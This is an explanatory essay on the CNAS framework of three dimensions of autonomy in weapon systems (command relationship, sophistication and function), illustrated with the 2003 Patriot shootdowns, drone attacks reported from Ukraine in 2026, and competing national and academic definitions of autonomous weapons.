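# Three dimensions of machine autonomy in weapons: command relationship, sophistication and function

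## Where the framework came from and what it separates

The three dimensions of machine autonomy are a framework for describing what a machine does by itself and what it leaves to people. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz set it out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Governments had held their first United Nations talks on autonomous weapons the year before, and Scharre and Horowitz thought that people in the debate were using the word "autonomy" for at least three different ideas.

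Their own example compares a toaster with a mine. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and in their account both have the human "out of the loop", because nobody can intervene once somebody has set the machine going. Most toasters do have a cancel button, but the comparison holds for one without it. If autonomy were a single quantity, the two machines would have about the same amount of it. They differ in their task, since the toaster browns bread and the mine kills people.

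The framework therefore separates three dimensions of a machine's autonomy. The first is the *command relationship*. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for someone to act before it continues (semi-autonomous). With a human on the loop, it acts without waiting, but someone monitors it and can stop it (human-supervised). With a human out of the loop, it acts and no one can intervene (fully autonomous). The second dimension is *sophistication*, or how complex the machine's processing is, from the mechanical response of a trip wire to learned behaviour. The third is *function*, the particular task the machine performs or decision it makes. The toaster and the mine match in command relationship and sophistication but differ in function.

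A single machine can also be autonomous in some functions and not in others. A self-driving car steers, brakes and changes lanes on its own, and may pick the route, but a person chooses the destination. For this reason Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, called it meaningless to ask when machines will reach "full autonomy". He wrote that no system will perform every military task by itself, and that people will still choose each system's mission and set its limits. The framework still includes the label "fully autonomous", but applies it to one function at a time.

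### Autonomy, weapon system, engagement

Scharre and Horowitz define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input once someone has activated it, and they count software as a machine. The definition does not require intelligence or free will, so it covers anti-lock brakes, air bags, and the automatic collision avoidance system on some military aircraft, which takes control when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. It also covers a program that only recommends actions to a commander.

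Because the framework defines autonomy by the absence of human "input", it counts a machine as having a kind of autonomy even when a person watches it and can switch it off. The Arms Control Association's review of *Army of None*, Scharre's later book, defines autonomy as the ability to perform a task "without human supervision". Taken literally, that definition would exclude every machine with a human on the loop.

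Scharre and Horowitz use *weapon system* to cover the munition, the platform that launches it, the sensor, the targeting process and anything else an attack requires, such as communications links. These parts may sit on several different platforms. The answer to the first question depends on how much of the system one considers. A missile that nobody can recall after launch seems to involve no human when considered alone, but the whole system also involves a pilot, who decided which aircraft to attack before firing. Scharre and Horowitz often shorten "autonomous weapon system" to "autonomous weapon", but they still mean the whole system.

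The working paper does not define *engagement*, but it lists engagement-related tasks, including tracking and identifying potential targets, aiming, selecting and prioritising targets, timing the shot, homing and detonation. Two months later, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre came closer to a definition when he spoke of engaging specific targets "by the use of force". On that reading, an engagement is the use of force against a particular target, and a machine may perform some of its tasks while a person performs others.

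### The trouble with levels of autonomy

Writers on the subject had usually tried to place machines on a scale of "levels of autonomy". Scharre and Horowitz complained that one writer's levels rarely matched another's, and they noted that the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had rejected the idea. The board is a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, and its task force had reviewed many of the Pentagon's own studies of levels.

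Besides the mismatched scales, the board objected that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to the work that the computer and its operator do together. Levels also imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that designers can build a class of vehicle to run at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a system performs several functions at once. Some need a human in the loop and others do not, so the system can be at more than one level at a time.

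The board attributed much of the trouble to a misreading of Thomas Sheridan's taxonomy of human-machine collaboration. Sheridan, a researcher whose early work on the subject was for NASA, had meant to give people a vocabulary for describing the state of the interaction at any point in a mission. Planners later treated his categories as successive levels to reach and based development roadmaps on them. According to the board, the resulting designs were brittle, needed extra staff to work around their gaps, and adapted poorly to new missions.

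In place of levels the board proposed that designers examine a system from three sides, which it called facets:

- **Cognitive echelon.** Who in the chain of command uses the function? The operator of a vehicle controls its movement and sensors, a team leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the situation and prepares for contingencies. At each rank, designers can give a function to the computer, to the person or to both.
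- **Mission timeline.** The division of work may change between the start, the middle and the end of a mission, or when something unexpected happens.
- **Trade spaces.** Adding autonomy improves one thing at a cost to another. A system that designers have tuned to give precise results in situations they understand may, for instance, fail badly in one they did not foresee. The board listed five such trades and wanted designers to make them openly.

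These three facets differ from the three dimensions that CNAS published later, though the two sets are easy to confuse. The board was writing for people who design and buy equipment, while Scharre and Horowitz wanted terms for a political argument about which weapons raise new problems. Both groups consider, function by function, what the human does and what the machine does. Scharre and Horowitz also cite a guidance document from a group of NATO countries that recommended referring to "autonomous functions" rather than autonomous vehicles. The CNAS dimensions do not include rank and time, which were central for the board.

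The two also differ over supervision. The board insisted that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level" and denied that fully autonomous systems exist, while CNAS has a category for machines that nobody can stop. The two views are compatible if supervision includes the limits that designers write into the software beforehand, a point the board itself stressed, but such limits give much weaker control than an off switch.

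### The authors, and how the list changed

Scharre had served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, and from 2008 to 2013 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Margaret Roth, who interviewed him for the magazine *Army AL&T*, reports that he headed the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive's definitions depend largely on whether a human operator has selected the target. Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania with a part-time post at CNAS.

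Their working paper takes a position on policy. They commend the campaigners who had started the debate, but argue that concluding in favour of a ban before understanding the weapons is "putting the cart before the horse". They also say that a definition of autonomous weapons that includes a wide range of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. Scharre helped to write American policy, so readers may want to treat those conclusions with some care. The three dimensions do not depend on them, and someone who favours a ban can use the same three questions to specify exactly what it should cover.

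Scharre and Horowitz published the working paper on 13 February 2015. Scharre's article appeared five days later on War on the Rocks, a website about national security. The paper credits its section on autonomy to that article, so the wording of the dimensions appears to be Scharre's.

On 13 April Scharre presented the framework to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. He used it again in a chapter he finished after the meeting, which opens Williams and Scharre's NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*. *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons for a general audience, followed in 2018. *Notes on autonomous agents from The Army of None*, a reader's set of extracts, reproduces the passage on the dimensions, and a review from AI and Faith gives them in the same order and almost the same words.

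| Where | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre and Horowitz, and Scharre alone, February 2015 | "human-machine command-and-control relationship" | "complexity of the machine" | "type of decision being automated" |
| CNAS, UN talk, April 2015 | "relationship between the human and the machine" | "degree of intelligence of the machine" | "which tasks the autonomous system is performing" |
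| Williams and Scharre, NATO volume | "human–machine command-and-control relationship" | "sophistication of the machine's decision making" | "type of decision or function being automated" |
| *Army of None*, 2018 | "type of task the machine is performing" | "relationship of the human to the machine" | "sophistication of the machine's decision-making" |

"Sophistication" had thus replaced "complexity" before the book came out. The new heading is better, because a jet engine is complex in the ordinary sense, but the number of its parts doesn't indicate how it processes information. Scharre changed little else. The NATO chapter still refers to a spectrum of complexity and keeps the earlier examples, and in the book he also calls the dimension "intelligence". "Sophistication" was still in use in 2021, when Frank Sauer, in an interview published as Metis' *Human machine interaction*, explained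 "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" as names that people give to different degrees of it.

The more important change is that function moved from last place to first. In February 2015 Scharre and Horowitz had already said that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless one names the task. In April Scharre told the delegates that the task was "undoubtedly the most important" of the three dimensions. He said their discussion that week was about one task in particular, the decision to attack a specific target. An autonomous weapon would take over that task from a human. It would not need to be very intelligent to do so, and he gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which plays on its own without being self-aware.

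The book puts function first, as he had in the ranking he gave the delegates. It also ties the other two dimensions more closely to function, because it describes the human's relationship to the machine, and the machine's sophistication, when the machine performs *that task*. Each description therefore covers a weapon doing one job rather than the whole weapon. A full description becomes a profile that lists the system's functions and records the command relationship and sophistication for each.

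The book illustrates function by contrasting a thermostat with Skynet, the computer that controls nuclear weapons in the *Terminator* films. This example is weaker than the older one of the toaster and the mine, which differ in task but are equally sophisticated. Skynet is also far more sophisticated than a thermostat, so a reader cannot tell how much of the danger comes from its task and how much from its sophistication.

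### The question of authority

The three dimensions do not establish when a machine that people have given a task has also gained real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right to decide. Scharre and Horowitz did not pose the question in those words, but their dimensions bear on it. Acting alone is plainly not enough for authority in any interesting sense, since a toaster also acts alone.

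Scharre later told C4ISRNET, in *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war* (2018), that the bounds on a weapon's autonomy depend on its task and also on how long it may search, over how large an area, and for how wide a set of targets. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, he compared a tightly bounded missile to a police dog that an officer sends after a fleeing suspect, and contrasted it with a stray that roams the streets and attacks whomever it chooses. An article from the US Air Force's Air University similarly describes autonomy as the delegation of decisions. A superior sets bounds on what a subordinate may do, and the subordinate reports back for guidance when close to one of them.

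Bounds of this kind help to measure the authority of a machine that acts, but they are less useful for a machine that is only allowed to recommend. Suppose each recommendation needs the approval of an officer who has neither the time nor the information to reject it. The officer holds the formal authority, and under the framework there is a human in the loop. This doesn't settle whether the officer or the machine controls what happens next, and the answer may differ from one function to another.

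## Command relationship: whether a human can approve or stop the machine

The three command relationships differ in whether a human must approve an attack and whether a human can stop it. With a human in the loop, the machine may find and track an aircraft, but it does not attack unless someone approves. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is distracted or unsure in effect allows it. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks without approval and the operator cannot stop it.

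| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the machine waits | Before the attack | Never | Never |
| What the human must do | Approve the attack | Watch, and step in if something is wrong | Nothing after activation |
| If the human does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |
| If the human objects | No attack | The attack stops, if the human is in time | The attack goes ahead |

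Scharre said in a talk to UN delegates, published by CNAS (2015), that these distinctions matter for the risk of machine error. With a person in the loop, a machine's mistake does harm only if the person approves it, whereas with a person on the loop, it does harm unless the person stops it in time.

When Scharre and Horowitz apply the terms to weapons, they ask whether a human has decided to attack the specific target or group of targets. That decision can come before the weapon does anything, so a pilot who fires a missile that nobody can recall is still in the loop for the choice of target. They also count a human-supervised weapon, which selects its own targets while a person can stop it, as a kind of autonomous weapon, and so does the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

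Under this definition, supervision requires both a way to monitor the weapon and a way to halt it. The operator needs live information to know when to halt the weapon, and a switch to do so.

### Stopping an attack and shutting the system down

"On the loop" can refer to two powers. The operator may be able to stop an attack before it does harm, by cancelling the shot or aborting a missile in flight. Or the operator may only be able to shut the system down after it has attacked the wrong target, so that it does not attack another.

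Definitions of a supervised weapon differ on whether operators must be able to stop it in time to limit the damage. Under the 2012 directive, designers must enable operators to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Scharre and Horowitz require only that operators can monitor the weapon and halt it if necessary. They concede that operators of existing defensive systems may not have time to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can still stop the system afterward.

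Suppose, to use invented figures, that a weapon fires every 5 seconds and its operator needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and press the stop button. If the operator starts to react at the first wrong shot, the weapon fires again at 5, 10 and 15 seconds, for a total of about four shots before it stops. The total is roughly the operator's reaction time divided by the interval between shots, so doubling the rate of fire doubles the number of shots. If the magazine holds only four rounds, the weapon will have fired them all before the operator can stop it.

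Advance warning lets the operator stop the weapon after fewer shots. If the display shows each target 12 seconds before the weapon fires, the operator stops it 8 seconds after the first shot, and it fires two shots instead of four. With at least 20 seconds of warning, the operator can prevent the first shot too. An operator can therefore stop a particular attack only if the warning is at least as long as the time they need to act. If the operator can abort a missile in flight, the flight time counts as part of the warning.

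All of this assumes that the display gives the operator some sign of the mistake. If it only repeats the machine's error, extra seconds won't help the operator notice it.

### Heyns's objection and CNAS's answer

Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, had raised a similar objection in April 2013, which Scharre and Horowitz quote in an appendix. Heyns used the same three terms, but he doubted that the power to override a machine would always be worth much. He wrote that robots often make decisions in nanoseconds and that the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. He considered humans "de facto out of the loop" in such circumstances and would class the weapon with fully autonomous ones.

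A computer may classify a target almost instantly but then have to wait half a minute for it to come within range, and the supervisor can use that time. This weakens the point about nanoseconds. The point about information is stronger because a slower machine would not solve the information problem.

Heyns and Scharre and Horowitz also disagree about how to classify the power to shut a system down. Heyns considered it compatible with full autonomy. He wrote that people would remain in a "wider loop" even with fully autonomous weapons, since they would set the goals, activate the machine and deactivate it if necessary. For Scharre and Horowitz, an operator who can monitor the weapon and switch it off is on the loop. A defensive system whose crew can only shut it down after a wrong shot could therefore be described as fully autonomous or as having a human on the loop, even if both sides agreed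 on all the facts about it.

Scharre and Horowitz's account of existing weapons contains an answer to Heyns, though they do not reply to him by name. Almost all supervised weapons in service defend against attacks that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Aegis on ships and Patriot on land shoot down aircraft and missiles. Close-in guns such as Phalanx are a last defence against missiles that get through. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and 25 navies had bought it by 2015. Active protection systems such as the Russian Arena and the Israeli Trophy destroy rockets on their way to an armoured vehicle. People write beforehand the rules for what counts as a threat. The operators know which targets the system is engaging and can halt it, but they do not approve each one.

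CNAS's figure of at least 30 countries includes countries that were developing such systems as well as those using them. The working paper sometimes describes them all as users, but its list names exactly 30 countries that "employ or have in development" at least one system. South Africa, for example, is listed for a vehicle defence that its makers expected to introduce in 2015. The count is also more than a decade old and omits Ukraine, which has operated Patriot since 2023, so 30 is better read as a minimum for 2015 than as a current total.

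Two features of these systems reassured Scharre and Horowitz:

- **Narrow use.** The systems defend bases and vehicles with people in them, and they fire at missiles, rockets and aircraft and not at people. Operators watch them in real time.
- **Physical access.** The operators are on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon. If the software fails or an attacker takes it over, they can disable the hardware by hand.

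Physical access is a good safeguard against a machine that keeps firing, but it doesn't prevent the first wrong shot, and reaching the hardware probably takes longer than pressing a key. Narrow use makes mistakes rarer and limits the harm, but it doesn't give the operator more control over a particular shot. Heyns's objection is about control, which CNAS's answer about risk doesn't address, so a weapon could satisfy CNAS and still be open to that objection.

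The phrase "not people" also needs qualifying, since most of the aircraft these systems can shoot down have crews. A South Korean sentry robot designed to target people may not fit the description at all. Scharre and Horowitz note that some sources report that it can fire by itself under supervision, while others report that a person has to authorise each shot.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

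During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The incidents are a good test of CNAS's answer because the batteries were defending troops and bases and had crews at the controls.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), published by CNAS, explains how operators control the Patriot system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve its crews' vigilance after the shootings. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The same equipment can therefore have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on a switch setting. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile after launch.

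The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where radar clutter is heavier and misidentification is more likely. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and in Hawley's account the Army became complacent afterward. It then cut its crews' training and experience.

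The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the official findings on the first shooting. Late on 22 March 2003 a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried it with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which an aircraft answers a coded radio signal, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

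The board of inquiry found several causes:

- **Classification.** The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and by the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
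- **Information.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.
- **Training.** The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, but it was referring to the battery working without direct links to its battalion headquarters, not to the autonomy of the machine.

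The crew had about one minute to decide, three times as long as the operator in the invented example needs. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had time to hold fire but little reason to, because the symbol and the missing IFF reply both suggested a missile. Heyns's point about information fits this case much better than his point about speed.

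The command relationship is less clear. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a human in the loop, but it does not name the mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, called the operating protocol "largely automatic", and Hawley traces both shootings to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. The crew may have approved the shot or only failed to stop it. Given what they saw and how the Army had trained them, they might have shot down the Tornado even if the system needed their approval to fire.

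On 2 April, two Patriot missiles brought down the F/A-18 of Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier (The Register, 2004). The Patriot's operating mode is known in this case, and Hawley's account shows that the command relationship changed during the engagement.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a chance to check each target before firing. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. In practice this put a human in the loop. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no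 ballistic missile, and when the interceptor turned on its seeker, it found the F/A-18.

The order removed the only step at which the system waited for a human. From then on the humans were on the loop, and the director either didn't know this or had forgotten it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not ended the engagement after the launch, though the system allowed him to. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. He doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

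The Defense Science Board put the two shootings in context. Patriot engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With up to about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions, and it recommended more operator oversight and control.

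However, human oversight can make a defence less effective. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so the new rule more or less removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, and the rule was never tested. Hawley accepts that a defence facing a large salvo needs a high level of automation, and warns that operators who distrust the machine and supervise it too closely may be overwhelmed.

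Hawley, who spent much of his career trying to make human supervision work, is still pessimistic about it. People are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening. The general who asked for the Army study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. In Hawley's experience, officials would claim "positive human control" when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Heyns had written something similar four years earlier.

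### When the link is lost

A lost radio link can change the command relationship as abruptly as the order to the Patriot launchers did. If a drone selects its own targets under an operator's supervision and carries on after the link fails, the operator can no longer call it off and is out of the loop, although the drone itself hasn't changed. CNAS's argument about physical access doesn't apply here, because nobody is aboard to pull out a cable. A drone that needs approval for each attack is safer in this respect, because without a link it can't receive approval and won't attack unless its designers have programmed it to go ahead anyway. The command relationship therefore depends partly on what the designers have programmed the machine to do when it loses contact.

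Scharre told the UN delegates that jamming was one of the main reasons militaries might want autonomous weapons, but he also described ways to manage without them. An uncrewed aircraft that has lost contact can still carry out surveillance, or strike fixed targets that people approved before it left. If a weak link survives, a person can still authorise attacks on new targets, because this needs only about the bandwidth of a 1990s dial-up modem. The pressure to remove human approval arises when there is no link and the military wants the aircraft to hunt moving targets or defend itself.

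In the summer of 2026 the press reported two cases of drones attacking without a link to a human operator. *New Scientist* published the first on 10 June. According to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine that drones set to destroy anything in a given area had been tested two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar. The source was the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whom Tom's Hardware quotes as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

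The evidence for this is thin. The Lithuanian news site Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy, who had supplied the technology, was not present at the test. There was no footage of the attacks, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not reply to questions. Small Wars Journal therefore qualifies its account with "if confirmed". Some later accounts also blur whether the drones ever had a communications link, which matters for the command relationship. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes them as "cut off" from their link, which suggests they lost it in flight, but Lrytas reports that there was no connection to them at all. If Lrytas is right, nobody could have stopped the drones at any point after launch.

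The second case is better documented, though most of the evidence comes from one side in the war. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. Operators had directed the drone to the petrol station, and on the last stretch it chose a target by itself, using software trained to recognise propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building before reaching a tank, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

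Ukrainian investigators inferred that the drone was autonomous partly because they found no antenna for remote control and air defence officers had picked up no radio traffic from the half-dozen or so aircraft in its group. The computer modules they recovered, from this attack and from intact test drones, were also unencrypted and held terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia, which makes the modules, confirmed only that the photographs showed its product. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the company does not sell it in Russia but that resellers offer it. The account of what the software did on this flight comes from Ukrainian officers, investigators and the experts who examined the wreckage.

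The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could call the drone back, but they don't show that it chose its own target, because a cruise missile on a pre-programmed route to a fixed building needs no radio link either. The investigators depend on the code for that claim, since it shows what the software could recognise and attack. The drone hit the wall before reaching a target, so nobody can check which object it had selected.

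## Sophistication: from simple triggers to systems that learn

Sophistication concerns how a machine turns what it senses into action, regardless of who can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz place four words people use for machines on a spectrum.

| Word | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | A very simple, mechanical response to the surroundings | Trip wire, mine, toaster, mechanical thermostat |
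| Automated | A more complex system that follows rules | Programmable thermostat, self-driving car |
| Autonomous | Self-direction, self-learning or emergent behaviour that nobody can directly predict by inspecting the code | A robot that taught itself to walk, the Nest "learning thermostat" |
| Intelligent | No agreed criterion; the word covers anything from skill in one narrow field to general intelligence | The chess computer Deep Blue; possible future machines with general intelligence |

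"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the framework. A toaster has autonomy in the general sense, but it ranks lowest on this scale.

Three kinds of thermostat show the differences clearly because they all do the same job. A mechanical thermostat closes a switch when the room cools. A programmable one follows a timetable its owner typed in. A learning thermostat works out the timetable from how people adjust the temperature, so its manufacturer can't tell from the code when the heating will come on in a particular house.

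Scharre and Horowitz admit that the grades have no clear boundaries and that people may disagree about what to call a given machine. One common kind of software is hard to grade. Developers train an image classifier on labelled pictures, stop the training, and load the finished program onto a drone. Most AI systems are "static" in this way, according to Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad whose article Homeland Security Newswire republished. She adds that the weapons in the two drone attacks reported from Ukraine in the summer of 2026 did not adapt to battlefield data.

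Such a program does not learn during a flight. It does the same arithmetic with the same stored numbers on every picture, which makes it seem automated. It also meets the criterion for "autonomous", because no engineer wrote those numbers as rules and nobody can tell by reading them which objects the drone will mistake for a propane tank. Whether it is self-learning depends on whether learning that ended before take-off counts.

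Scharre has moved the self-driving car from one grade to another. In 2015 it was an example of an automated system, but in *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Sauer and Scharre, 2021), he used it to illustrate the "autonomous" grade because it makes choices in order to reach a goal. The criterion had changed from unpredictability to the pursuit of goals. He also said that the labels drift because people call a machine autonomous while it doesn't exist yet or seems mysterious, then decide it is only automated once they can see how it works.

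Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, take the same three terms from the literature and treat self-learning as the mark of an autonomous machine. But they also grade a machine partly by how often it needs its operator, which combines sophistication with the command relationship, the two dimensions that Scharre and Horowitz were trying to separate.

### Complexity, competence and predictability

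One problem with the scale is that it combines three properties: how complicated the design is, how well the machine does its job, and how well people can predict what it will do. These properties often don't change together, although moving up the scale suggests that machines become more complicated, more capable and less predictable all at once. An airliner on autopilot, for example, is far more complicated than a paper dart, but it is much easier to predict where it will land.

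A weapon can also be more competent without being more predictable. In a hypothetical example, an army wants a roadside device that attacks only tanks. It could use a pressure plate that fires at anything heavier than 30 tonnes, or a camera with a trained classifier. In a trial with 100 civilian vehicles, the plate would have attacked ten, all heavily loaded lorries, and the classifier two.

The classifier is better at the job, but the commander knows what the plate will do and can prevent its mistakes by keeping heavy lorries off the road. The classifier's two mistakes were a lorry carrying pipes and a bus in evening light, and the commander can't predict the next one from them. The cruder device may therefore be safer if the army controls the traffic, but otherwise the classifier probably is.

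In the 2021 interview, Scharre said that people arguing about autonomous weapons picture either the Terminator or "a 'Roomba' with a gun on it". He thought both were probably bad ideas, but for different reasons. Some problems come from systems that are "not smart enough", like the armed Roomba, and others might come from very sophisticated ones. He did not explain the second danger at that point, but later in the interview he called systems built with deep learning (the training of large neural networks) very impressive in narrow applications but "very brittle" when their surroundings change.

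Brittleness complicates his division, because a trained classifier can be sophisticated in design and still not smart enough for the job. The published interview gives the example of a picture that a neural network misclassifies as a banana with high confidence, but classifies correctly when somebody alters the colours. A person would find the mistake very hard to anticipate.

Scharre concluded that defining autonomous weapons by the intelligence of the machine is "largely a fruitless exercise". He preferred to ask whether the weapon can search for targets, decide to attack them and carry out the attack on its own. His view concerns definitions, so sophistication may still matter a great deal to the risk.

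### Sophistication as part of the definition

Some governments and scholars have nevertheless put sophistication into the definition of an autonomous weapon. The best-known example is the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine manual *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017). In the manual, an automated system follows predefined rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, though a human may still be present. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

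Knowing a system's rules is not always enough to predict its output, because the output also depends on the input. A mine follows a very simple rule, but nobody knows who will step on it. With long programs, even knowing the rules and the input may not be enough. Programmers wrote Deep Blue's rules, but nobody could work out its next move without doing the same calculation as the machine.

A larger consequence of the "higher-level intent" test is that a government could renounce autonomous weapons, as defined, and still build weapons that find and attack targets on their own. A drone that flies over an area and attacks everyone it finds counts as merely automated, because it does not understand what its commander wants. So does the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that picks out its own targets with a simple seeker. The ministry stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no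 intention of developing them, and that such systems did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all".

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, make much the same complaint. They compared 12 definitions from states and international organisations and found the British threshold unusually high. They also quote the campaign group Article 36, which observed that the UK's assurances "could appear progressive" without constraining anything. France's 2016 definition likewise describes weapons that "do not currently exist". Of the 12, only the French definition and a Chinese one from 2018 mention learning, and the Chinese one requires the device to be able to expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations.

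Taddeo and Blanchard think the other definitions are wrong to leave learning out. They propose their own, which draws on computer science and has these main parts:

- **Internal states.** The weapon must be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent. An internal state is the machine's configuration at a given moment, such as the values in a neural network.
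- **Transition rules.** It "may also" be able to change its transition rules, the rules by which it moves from one state to the next. This is what they mean by adaptability, or learning.
- **Force.** People deploy it to exert kinetic force against a physical object or a person, and it can identify, select or attack the target without another agent.

Human control is not part of the test, since people may operate such a weapon in, on or out of the loop.

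A programmable thermostat that switches from its night setting to its day setting at seven o'clock has changed its internal state. A learning thermostat that moves the switch to half past six, because the family has started getting up earlier, has changed a transition rule. Taddeo and Blanchard require only the first ability. They exclude landmines, which merely react to a trigger, but accept systems that follow fixed rules. Their threshold for autonomy therefore appears to fall near the bottom of Scharre and Horowitz's scale, between "automatic" and "automated", and far below the British threshold.

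Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated November, argue against definitions of both kinds, which they group together as the "demanding view". They start from the definition that the US Department of Defense and the Red Cross share in substance, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. They argue that each extra requirement excludes some weapons that plausibly belong under the term. They want a basic definition to be neutral, so it should not guarantee in advance that the weapons don't exist yet or settle whether they are lawful.

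The first objection succeeds against the British definition. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry designed that definition to serve a political aim, and they note that its 2022 replacement is softer, though still narrower than the American one. The objection is weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which would include a missile-defence system that follows fixed rules. The existing weapon it clearly excludes as too simple is the mine. That is not obviously a fault, since Scharre and Horowitz thought a definition that covered large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong.

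The legal objection is based on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires states to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use. Article 51 forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. Lundgren and Wood argue that no state could properly test a weapon that rewrites itself in the field, so a definition that includes this ability makes every autonomous weapon illegal from the outset. They make the same objection to including the ability to change internal states, and write that deploying a system with "such a capability" would be "fundamentally illegal".

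This goes too far. Patriot changes its internal state whenever it reclassifies a track, and nobody thinks that makes it unlawful. Taddeo and Blanchard's wording makes changing the transition rules optional. But a later passage of their article invites the misreading, because it omits the "may" and describes an agent "endowed with some abilities" for changing those rules. Lundgren and Wood also point out that in later papers Taddeo and Blanchard criticise autonomous weapons on the assumption that they learn continuously. The objection is fair against such arguments, which attribute a problem with one kind of autonomous weapon to all of them.

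Learning in the field may not always be unlawful, either. A state might let a weapon adjust itself only within limits it had tested beforehand. Elsewhere in the draft, Lundgren and Wood write more cautiously that such systems "likely would be illegal".

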